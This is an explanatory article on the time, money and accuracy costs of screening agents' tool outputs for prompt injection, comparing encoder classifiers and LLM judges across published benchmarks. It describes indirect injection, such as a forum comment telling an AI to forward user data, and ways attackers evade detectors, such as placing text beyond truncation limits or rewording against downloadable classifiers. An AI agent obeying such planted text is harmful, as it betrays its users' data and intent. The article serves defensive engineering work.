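# Latency and cost of screening for prompt injection in production

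## What inline screening is and how its cost is counted

Inline screening is a check for prompt injection in text that an application built on a language model is about to use. Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. A detector reads the text while the application is still serving a request, early enough for the verdict to affect what happens next. Each check takes some time and costs some money.

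Suppose a user asks an agent (a language model that can operate other software) to summarize a long forum thread. The model cannot open a web page itself, so it issues a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program passes to a browser. The browser fetches the page and returns its text, the tool output. Deep in the comments, an attacker has written that any AI asked about this page must first do something else, such as forward the user's data. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same example in *BrowseSafe* to introduce attacks on browser agents. Such an injection is called indirect because it arrives in a web page, file or tool result and not from the user. It can succeed because the user's request and the page both reach the model as text, and Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that an agent cannot tell instructions from data by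 position alone.

A detector can screen a page synchronously, with the agent waiting for the verdict, or asynchronously, with the agent continuing while the check runs and the application intervening if the verdict is bad. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool outputs before they enter the coding agent's context and attaches a warning to suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues instead run their classifier while the model plans its next step, and replace a flagged page with a placeholder that explains what happened.

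### Scores and written answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; 2,048 tokens are roughly 1,500 words of English. An encoder classifier is a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that reads all the tokens in one pass and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as an injection. An LLM judge is a generative language model prompted or fine-tuned to say whether a text contains an injection. It reads the text, then writes its answer one token at a time. An activation probe is a very small classifier that uses internal states the main model has already computed, so it avoids most of the reading and doesn't have to write an answer.

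Generating text adds delay. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, logged 3,549 steps of customer-service agents and found that each extra output token added about 19 milliseconds to the wait, while input length had no measurable effect between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Those were calls to the agents' main model, but a judge generates text in the same way. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) directly compares two generative guard models that review an agent's actions on the same type of GPU (the graphics processor on which most language models run). One wrote only a verdict of about 3 tokens and took 0.15 seconds per step. The other wrote 78 tokens, including its reasons, and took 1.57 seconds, although it was half the size. A judge can also work much like a classifier. Liu takes a judge's score from the first token alone, as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", so the judge never has to write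 a full answer.

### Time per check, added latency and throughput

The time per check runs from when the application submits a text to when it receives a verdict. Added latency is the extra time that a user or agent waits because of screening, and it can be much shorter than the check itself. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares a model's response time with and without a guardrail, measured from the submission of the request to the release of the final response. Every guardrail in that test added zero latency, because the main model took longer to write its 200 tokens than any guardrail took to decide. The guardrails still cost money, because they used computation and memory on a second GPU. If a check takes *c* seconds and the agent has *w* seconds of other work that can run at the same time, the added latency is *c* − *w*, or zero if *w* is larger.

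Neither quantity is a single number, because the same detector is faster on some requests than on others. Measurements are usually summarized by percentile: 50% of checks finish within the p50 (the median), 95% within the p95 and 99% within the p99. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a version of its detector whose component times summed to 38 milliseconds. End to end, over 100 prompts, the median was 41 milliseconds, the mean 53 and the p99 326. The p99 is imprecise because it depends on the slowest one or two prompts, but a mean that far above the median also suggests that a few checks were very slow. If slow checks occur at random, an agent that makes 40 checks has about a one-in-three chance that at least one takes longer than the p99.

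Throughput is the number of checks a machine completes per second when it always has work waiting. Servers raise it by processing several texts together as a batch, which makes published figures easy to misread. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) reports 37 milliseconds per item in batches of 32, or about 27 items a second. But the whole batch takes about 1.2 seconds, so no item finishes in 37 milliseconds. A single request to the same detector took 404 milliseconds at the median and 513 at the p95; faster serving software reduced these to 293 and 370. The paper reports throughput and latency separately, but a reader who mistook the throughput figure for latency would underestimate the median latency by a factor of eight to eleven.

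### What a latency figure depends on

A figure like "ten milliseconds per check" means little unless you know how long the text was, what hardware ran the detector, how many texts were in each batch and what network the request crossed.

Screening time depends on input length and hardware. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) timed a very light detector on a laptop without a GPU and found that the mean rose from 0.9 milliseconds for a 100-word document to 2.9 milliseconds for 500 words. For Prompt Guard 2, a family of small classifiers from Meta, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports 9.2 to 9.5 milliseconds per input on an H100, a data-center GPU. Zhang and colleagues report 0.19 seconds for the same models on an ordinary processor, about 20 times as long. The processor may not account for all of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues tested whole web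 pages.

Batch size can change a speed comparison even on a single machine. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guardrail reaches a decision 133 times faster than the larger reasoning model used to train it when requests come one at a time, but only 23 times faster in batches of 50. It avoids comparing raw inference times across studies because hardware, batch sizes and settings differ too much.

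Most benchmarks run on one machine, so network delay is easy to overlook. In one of Sreenivasa's tests, the round trip between the client and the model service took about 200 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond classifier behind that connection would take about 210. Other traffic can also add delay. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a small request to a text-embedding service at 5.6 milliseconds when the service was otherwise idle and at 200 when large documents were filling the same queue.

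*GLiGuard* (2026) is a decent example of how to report speed. It gives throughput for batches of 1 to 16 at a fixed length of 256 tokens, and latency for single requests of 64 to 1,024 tokens, all on one named GPU. An operator who screens longer tool outputs over a network would still need to take new measurements.

### Budgets for time and money

A screening budget is a limit on added latency and on spending per request. Operators set the budget relative to the main model's own time and price, because 150 milliseconds is a lot for an autocomplete box but very little for an agent that takes several seconds between actions.

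*Persona Guardrail* (2026) explicitly sets its latency budget as a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, which works out at under 100 milliseconds for 90% of guardrail calls. The system met that target at every load tested, from 5 to 50 requests per second. Over the same range, its 99th-percentile latency (p99) rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, crossing 100 at 30 requests per second. Because the same system can meet a 100-millisecond limit at the p90 and miss it at the p99, depending on the load, a budget has to specify both the percentile and the load.

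In the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, the main agent took 3.75 seconds per step. The guard that wrote out its reasons added 42% to the time for each step, and the terse guard added 4%. Whether 42% is acceptable is a product decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes it as well within the latency budget of an interactive agent, but a person watching the agent work might disagree.

The price of a check depends on who hosts the detector. If a provider hosts it and bills by the token, each check costs the number of tokens read times the input price, plus the number written times the output price. If the operator runs it on their own machine, each check costs the machine's hourly price divided by the number of checks it actually completes in an hour, so the cost per check rises when the machine sits idle. These costs can be compared with the main model's bill. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*,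 priced about 4,300 real coding-agent sessions at providers' list rates and found that a step (one model call plus the tools it requests) cost $0.07 at the median and $0.11 on average. The cheapest model in their price list cost $1 per million input tokens. At that rate, reading 2,048 tokens costs about $0.002, or 3% of the median step, not counting the judge's own instructions and its answer.

### False alarms as a cost

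A detector's recall is the share of injections it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share it misses. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both recall and the FPR, so neither number is very informative alone. In Rai's tests, two public classifiers had nearly the same recall, 89% and 90%, but one flagged 7% of harmless texts and the other 69%.

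Any accounting of screening should include false alarms because nearly all the text a production detector processes is harmless. Liu ran detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, with no attacks present. One detector gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score. Another flagged 30% of the outputs. The tasks averaged only three or four outputs each, but if every flag had stopped the task, this detector would have stopped 69% of them. The same detector flagged 7% of harmless texts in Rai's tests, so the false positive rate, like latency, depends on the text being screened.

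The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the application responds. Anthropic's coding agent has a separate classifier that reviews its actions, with an FPR of 0.4%, and a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry. Anthropic notes that even this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. Retries also add latency. If one takes 3 seconds of model time, an FPR of 1% adds an average of 30 milliseconds per check, which may well exceed the running time of a fast classifier. Zhang and colleagues tune their detector to an FPR of 1% and suggest that systems with less disruptive interventions could accept 5% or even 10% in exchange for much better recall.

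### The example agent

Screening costs recur. Zhang and colleagues note that a complex browsing task may need dozens or even hundreds of tool calls, each of which needs protection. To make sums comparable it helps to fix one case, the example agent:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 40 |
| Untrusted tool output per call | 2,048 tokens |
| Model time per step | 3 seconds |
| Screened tokens per run | 40 × 2,048 = 81,920 |
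| Model time per run | 40 × 3 = 120 seconds |

These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any product. The example agent makes one tool call per step, and the 120 seconds exclude the time the tools take to run.

Real agents vary widely around these values. *TraceDance* (2026) counts an average of 52 tool calls per session for Claude Code and 22 for OpenClaw, another agent, and *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports about 40 turns per episode on a customer-service benchmark. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, the median was 25 tool calls, but a few very long sessions raised the mean to 101. The median user request in those sessions needed 2 tool calls, and the 90th-percentile request needed 30. Forty calls could therefore plausibly be a whole session or a single unusually demanding request.

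The assumed 2,048 tokens is somewhat high for coding. Zhu and colleagues found that the context grew by about 1,750 tokens on average at steps that followed a tool call, and some of that growth is the model's own writing. For web browsing the assumption is probably too low, because the evaluation in *BrowseSafe* allowed for pages of up to 80,000 tokens. The assumed 3 seconds is close to the median of 2.7 seconds that Sreenivasa's agents waited per model call, with 90% of steps between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds, but the coding agents' median was 4.9 seconds. When the main model is slower, a given check adds proportionally less latency, and an asynchronous check has more time to finish without causing a delay.

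## Encoder classifiers: one pass, one score

Most of the small detectors that operators download and run themselves are encoder classifiers. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M. The names refer to how many million parameters (numbers learned in training) each model uses for most of its computing. An encoder doesn't generate a written answer, so a check takes about the same time whatever the verdict.

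### From text to verdict

A check begins with the tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. If the text has more tokens than the encoder accepts at once, the software splits it into windows. Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens, and the advice in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel. The example agent's 2,048-token tool output fills four windows. (Strictly it spills into a fifth, because the tokenizer adds a marker at each end of every window, but four keeps the sums simple.)

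Each window goes through the encoder in one forward pass. The encoder represents every token as a list of numbers and updates all the lists together, layer by layer, so that each token's numbers reflect the words around it. A small final layer, the classification head, turns the result into a score. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a detector whose head reads only the list at the first position, which training has turned into a summary of the window. Other designs average the lists for all the tokens. The software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5 by default.

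A detector that splits a text into several windows has to combine their scores. Zhang and colleagues flag a whole page if the detector flags any part of it, and Liu takes the highest window score, which has the same effect. This rule catches an injection anywhere in the text, but it also gives every harmless text several chances to set off a false alarm. If each window had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows erred independently, a four-window output would have a 3.9% chance of one. Errors in windows from the same document are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower. An operator who tunes the threshold on single windows still needs to check it on whole outputs.

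Splitting the input into windows can also cut an injection in half. Zhang and colleagues use windows that do not overlap. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's tests, uses overlapping windows, so it processes some tokens twice.

Some detectors truncate long inputs instead of splitting them. Addagada's reads only the first 256 tokens, and Liu truncated inputs to most of the other detectors at 512 or 2,048 tokens, as their documentation specifies. An attacker who can write at the bottom of a long page can therefore place an injection where the detector won't read it. Truncation also makes latency figures misleadingly low, since a 50-page document takes no longer to screen than a one-page document.

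### How much arithmetic a pass needs

A common estimate for one forward pass is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. For an 86-million-parameter encoder and a full window, that is 2 × 86,000,000 × 512, or about 88 billion operations. The example agent's tool output needs four times as many, about 352 billion.

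The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the encoder compares tokens with one another. In an encoder with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, attention adds at least 10 billion operations for a 512-token window. Attention operations grow with the square of the window length, so four short windows need far fewer of them than one long window covering the same text.

The parameter count in the formula should exclude the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because the encoder only copies out the rows it needs. For the multilingual model that Prompt Guard 2 86M is built on, Microsoft lists 86 million parameters in the backbone (the layers that do the computing) and 190 million in the embedding layer, which covers 250,000 tokens. A 512-token window uses at most 512 of those rows, but the whole table still has to be in memory. At two bytes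 per parameter, it takes about 380 megabytes, roughly two-thirds of the model's size.

This is why Liu lists Prompt Guard 2 86M at 279 million parameters. Using that number in the formula would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of three. Total parameter counts also make some size comparisons misleading. According to Microsoft, a popular English-only base model has the same 86-million-parameter backbone but a smaller table of 98 million. Detectors that use it are listed as 184M models, but they do about as much arithmetic per token as Prompt Guard 2 86M.

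### Why measured times are so much longer

Nvidia rates the A100, a data-center GPU, at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the 86M model's 88 billion operations would take 0.28 milliseconds. Meta reports latencies of 92.4 milliseconds for the 86M model and 19.3 for the 22M model on an A100 with 512 tokens, according to hipocap's copy of the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. The larger model's latency is about 330 times the theoretical minimum.

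Part of the gap can come from numerical precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's rating falls to 19.5 trillion operations per second, and the same pass takes at least 4.5 milliseconds. In most deployments, a bigger reason is that a single window is too little work for a GPU. A forward pass runs as a long series of small operations. The CPU has to launch each one, and most must wait for the one before. When the window is short, launching an operation can take longer than performing it. Tokenizing the text and copying data to the GPU also add time that the formula doesn't include.

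Addagada's timings on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, make this visible. The detector has the usual 86-million-parameter backbone, and every input is 256 tokens long:

| Inputs processed together | Time for the batch | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 ms | 11.6 ms |
| 8 | 18.4 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 32 | 42.1 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 64 | 73.8 ms | 1.2 ms |

The card does ten times as much useful arithmetic per second with 64 inputs as with one. Shortening a single input from 256 tokens to 128 halves the arithmetic but reduces the time only from 11.6 to 7.9 milliseconds. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 4 milliseconds for an input with no tokens.

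The batch of eight windows contains 2,048 tokens, the same as one tool output of the example agent. Scanning them together takes 18 milliseconds, compared with the 93 it would take to scan them one after another. So an operator who follows Meta's advice to scan segments in parallel gets most of the benefit of batching even when a single agent is the only traffic.

Other measurements also suggest that GPU speed is rarely the limit for small encoders. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines an encoder with a running memory of the conversation. It took 19 milliseconds per turn on both an A100 and a T4, a much weaker GPU, and 474 milliseconds on a free cloud machine without a GPU. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a median of 18.4 milliseconds and a p95 of 27.6 milliseconds on an A100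 for a classifier that uses MiniLM, one of the smallest encoders in common use.

A small enough model may not need a GPU. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) times several safety classifiers on a six-core desktop processor, one request at a time. The smallest, a 4-million-parameter network of an older type, had a median latency below 0.4 milliseconds. DistilBERT, a compact encoder, ran about five times as fast as a small generative model and classified adversarial prompts more accurately.

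### One model, many latencies

Published figures for Prompt Guard 2 vary widely. The table includes measurements from *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a comparison of security classifiers.

| Source | Hardware | Text | 22M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's card, copied by hipocap | A100 | 512 tokens | 19.3 ms | 92.4 ms |
| Datta and Rajasekar | not stated | prompts from five test sets | 16.0 ms | 16.1 ms |
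| Albrethsen and colleagues | A100 | chat turns | not tested | 4 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | CPU | web pages | 190 ms | 190 ms |

The two A100 figures for the 86M model differ by a factor of 23. Text length probably explains some of this, because chat turns are usually much shorter than 512 tokens. Albrethsen and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic where they could, while Meta's model card gives neither the precision nor the batch size.

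Meta's times for the two model sizes differ by a factor of 4.8, not far from the factor of 3.9 between the backbones, as expected if arithmetic were the bottleneck. Datta and Rajasekar's times are practically equal, which would fit a bottleneck in fixed overhead, since both models have 12 layers and need a similar number of launches. Meta may have timed a batch or used slower software. Precision alone can't explain Meta's times, because 88 billion operations in 92.4 milliseconds is under 1 trillion per second, about a twentieth of the A100's rated speed even in 32-bit arithmetic.

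Who did the timing doesn't explain the differences in reported latency either. Datta and Rajasekar also co-wrote *DeepContext*, yet their two papers report 16 and 4 milliseconds for the same model. Within *JavelinGuard*, the 86M model's average ranges from 15.8 to 26.3 milliseconds, depending on the test set.

The CPU figure is odd for a different reason: the 86M and 22M models have the same reported time, although arithmetic normally dominates on a CPU and should make the larger model clearly slower. Zhang and colleagues give the times in a figure caption, without naming the processor or the number of windows. For the larger model, 0.19 seconds is believable for one 512-token window. A long web page has dozens of windows, and screening it that quickly would take many processor cores working in parallel.

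Encoders were much faster than the other systems in the *DeepContext* timing table. An older encoder detector also took 4 milliseconds per turn, while three generative guard models took 43, 64 and 125 milliseconds. Cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon took 77, 81 and 235 milliseconds, including network delay, and GPT-5 nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, took 317. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists one guard model's time as 125 milliseconds in the table and 1,430 in the discussion.

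This uncertainty has a limited effect on the example agent. Running four windows one after another at Meta's 92.4 milliseconds each would add 370 milliseconds to a 3-second step, or 12%. Running them as a batch at Addagada's speed would add 18 milliseconds, or 0.6%. An operator can find out which figure is closer in an afternoon by timing the classifier on real tool outputs on the production machine.

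### Speed against accuracy in JavelinGuard

Fast verdicts are only useful if they are reasonably accurate. Datta and Rajasekar built several detectors by adding new classification heads to encoders. Most use the same encoder, which has 395 million parameters and reads up to 8,192 tokens in a single window. They compared these detectors with existing ones and with two OpenAI models prompted to act as judges. One of their test sets, JavelinBench, contains 3,927 prompts. About 28% are malicious, and many of the harmless ones look suspicious.

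| Detector on JavelinBench | Accuracy | FPR | Injections and jailbreaks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raudra 4.2 (their encoder) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 39 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 91.3% | 0.4% | 30.0% | 801 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 86.1% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 22 ms |

Raudra was about 20 times as fast as GPT-4o and made fewer errors overall, although GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. Averaged over five other test sets, however, GPT-4o was right 97.1% of the time and Raudra 92.8%. Datta and Rajasekar deliberately gave GPT-4o a short prompt to keep it fast, and they acknowledge that a better one might have raised its accuracy. Raudra scored perfectly on a test set of prompts from garak, a tool that generates attacks, but some of its training data also came from garak. The speed advantage is convincing, but the accuracy advantage depends on how closely the test resembles the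 training data, and none of these prompts is a tool output.

### Replaying an agent's tool outputs

Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) covers fifteen detectors, most of them encoders, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, used as LLM judges. The judges see the tool output and also the user's request, which the detectors normally do not see.

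The method relies on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline), that include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, all certain to be harmless because nobody had planted an injection in them.

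To obtain injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. Searching for the attack string missed every output with one particular attack, because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output. AgentDojo supplies its own attacks. For τ-bench, Liu put instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly control. A further test used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

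The main measure is recall at a 1% false-positive rate. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items, then measured the share of injections it caught. The blocked tasks in the table below come from a separate test that used only clean outputs and each detector's default threshold. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged at least one of its outputs.

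| Detector | Parameters | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 308M | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 308M | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 1.5B | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 279M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
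| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 71M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 68M | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 184M | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 184M | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen judge | 7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | not given | 9.0% |
| Llama judge | 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not given | 9.6% |

Two small detectors intended for agents, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, beat both judges on both agent benchmarks. By the estimate above, a 7-billion-parameter judge does about 80 times as much arithmetic as Prompt Guard 2 86M on the same text, but the extra computation did not improve the results here. This comparison covers only two fairly small judges with one prompt, so it may not hold for judges in general. The Llama judge's AgentDojo figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

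PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, so a team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have ended up with one of the worst for AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28.

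False alarms were much more predictable. Detectors that often flagged clean AgentDojo outputs also tended to flag clean τ-bench outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.67. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to rates on these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 67% of clean τ-bench outputs, but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails.

One published result seems to contradict the low false-alarm rates for Prompt Guard 2. Addagada writes that the 86M model flags 96% of harmless agent prompts and 98% of ToxicChat, a set of chat prompts. On ToxicChat, Datta and Rajasekar measured 1.6% for Prompt Guard 2 and 98% for the original Prompt Guard, so Addagada may have tested the older model.

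### What training data explains

Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for an audit, and Liu audited both. PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It does not contain the attack strings in Liu's test, but the same generator produced both halves of BIPIA and inserts the attacks into the same kinds of text. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but its inputs have the same form as those in AgentDojo and τ-bench, structured tool output with an instruction planted inside.

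In τ-bench, training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others.

This also casts doubt on one of the better results in *JavelinGuard*, where Raudra 4.2 classified 82% of a small BIPIA sample correctly, against 42% for GPT-4o. Datta and Rajasekar's training sources include the data for InjecGuard, a detector whose scores were identical to PIGuard's in Liu's tests. Raudra may have learned BIPIA's format in the same way.

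Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. On a private Meta benchmark of direct attacks, the 86M model had 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 also does fairly well on AgentDojo, whose attacks often include an explicit override. Most of BIPIA's attacks do not, and neither do many of the injections in Zhang and colleagues' web pages. Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly four out of five of the injections in those pages.

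*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for web pages. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. Training penalized a detector whenever the page with the injection did not score clearly above the clean version, so the detector could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. The text detector has 0.8 billion parameters and is built from a generative model, but it outputs a single score, as an encoder classifier does. On HTML pages its FPR was 1.35% and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 98.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to do the same job without such training, had an FPR of 14.3% and an F1 of 91.6. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, which favors the trained detector, but an operator who trains on the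 agent's own traffic would have the same advantage.

Simpler changes to the input can also reduce false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 86% to 4%. Neither change made a detector reliable on unfamiliar input. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR.

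### Attacks that stay still

Liu's recall figures are upper limits, partly because Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used in the test, whereas an operator has to choose it in advance. Both agent benchmarks are also simulations with tidy records, and real tool outputs are messier. AgentDojo's attacks all try to make the agent take an action, but BIPIA's have a wider range of goals. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of the injections that merely asked for an unrelated task, the original Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

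The most important limit is that every attack was static. Liu took the text from public benchmarks, and nobody rewrote an injection after a detector caught it, as a real attacker could. In *BrowseSafe++*, Zhang and colleagues attacked browser agents with a program that revised each failed injection based on the agent's response. Attacks that had worked on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95%. Those attacks targeted the agents themselves, not a detector in front of them, but an encoder may be an easier target because anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test a new wording every few milliseconds until one scores below the threshold.

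## LLM judges: paying for reading and writing

An LLM judge is slower than an encoder classifier because it does far more arithmetic for each token it reads and usually has to write an answer as well. To cut the reading time, an operator has to pick a smaller model or send less text. The writing time depends mostly on how long an answer the operator asks for.

### Prefill and decode

A judge works in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens together in one forward pass, much as an encoder does. During decode, it writes the answer, and each new token needs another pass because it depends on the tokens before it. The time for one check is therefore

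time = network + queue + prefill + output tokens × time per token

where the queue is the wait for a free place on the server.

At two operations per parameter, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations for each token it reads, about 93 times as many as an encoder with an 86-million-parameter backbone. Reading the example agent's 2,048-token tool output takes 33 trillion operations, or at least 0.1 seconds at an A100's rated speed.

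Decode, by contrast, is limited by how fast the GPU can read its memory. The arithmetic for one new token would take the A100 only 0.05 milliseconds, but the GPU also has to fetch every parameter from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. The 80-gigabyte A100 can read about 2 trillion bytes per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds. In prefill, a single fetch serves all 2,048 tokens, so writing one token takes about as long as reading 150.

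This is why a one-token verdict is much faster than one that follows written reasoning. Prefill already produces the probabilities for the first output token, so a "Yes" or "No" is ready after about 0.1 seconds. If the judge first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, decode adds 1.6 seconds and the check takes about 16 times as long. These times are minimums for a single request on an otherwise idle GPU. At the 19 milliseconds per token that Sreenivasa measured on a hosted model, the 200 tokens would take 3.8 seconds.

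*Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) times both reading (prefill) and writing for a model that runs in a web browser on an Apple M3 Max. Short questions that the model answered in a single pass took 110 to 200 milliseconds, nearly all of it prefill. When the model wrote text, each token took about 96 milliseconds, and 114 tokens took 10.9 seconds.

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Reasoning tokens are billed as output. With Haiku 5.5, reading the example agent's tool output would cost $0.0002 and writing 200 tokens would cost $0.0001, not counting the judge's instructions. GPT-6 Astra would cost 100 times as much. With either model, the 200 output tokens account for a third of the price but most of the processing time.

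### Judges on realistic web pages

Zhang and colleagues compared judges with smaller detectors on BrowseSafe-Bench, the benchmark they built for *BrowseSafe*, which has 11,039 sample web pages for training and 3,680 for testing. They took text from real websites, anonymized it and wrapped it in generated HTML. In the malicious samples, they either hid an injection in the markup, for example in an HTML comment, or had a language model work it into the visible text. They also added harmless distractors, such as hidden form fields, that resemble the places where attackers hide instructions. Across all detectors, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless pages passed) fell from 90% on pages with no distractors to 81% on pages with three.

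The table shows selected results. "Thinking" is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and a 32K budget allows up to about 32,000 tokens of it. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Setting | F1 | Recall | FPR | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | 0.360 | 22% | under 1% | 0.19 s (CPU) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | medium reasoning | 0.796 | 66% | under 1% | 0.5–5 s |
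| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | medium reasoning | 0.741 | 59% | under 1% | 0.5–5 s |
| GPT-5 | medium reasoning | 0.855 | 79% | 6% | about 2 s |
| Haiku 4.5 | no thinking | 0.810 | 87% | 27% | 0.5–5 s |
| Haiku 4.5 | 32K thinking | 0.808 | 86% | 27% | 0.5–5 s |
| Sonnet 4.5 | no thinking | 0.807 | 86% | 26% | 23–36 s |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32K thinking | 0.863 | 80% | 6% | 23–36 s |
| BrowseSafe | fine-tuned | 0.904 | 84% | 2% | under 1 s |

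Some of the latencies are rough. The range of 23 to 36 seconds covers all of Sonnet 4.5's settings. The range of 0.5 to 5 seconds comes from The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, which describes the paper's latency chart. The article gives one range for all the smaller models, presumably including Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models from OpenAI that judge a text against a policy the operator writes. They raised almost no false alarms but missed at least a third of the injections, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Sonnet 4.5 had the best F1 of the models that Zhang and colleagues did not train themselves. But a synchronous check with it would take 8 to 12 times as long as the example agent's whole 3-second step. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to classify between 419 and 669 of the 3,680 pages,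 depending on the setting. Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a flag, which an operator could also do, but the operator would still pay for the call and would learn nothing about why the page was suspicious.

### A fine-tuned model in the middle

The BrowseSafe model had the highest F1 and still answered in under a second. It falls between a small encoder and a large general-purpose judge. Zhang and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, in a single pass over the training pages. All of those parameters have to fit in memory, but the model uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Reading a token therefore takes about 35 times as much arithmetic as with an 86-million-parameter encoder, and less than half as much as with the 8-billion-parameter judge.

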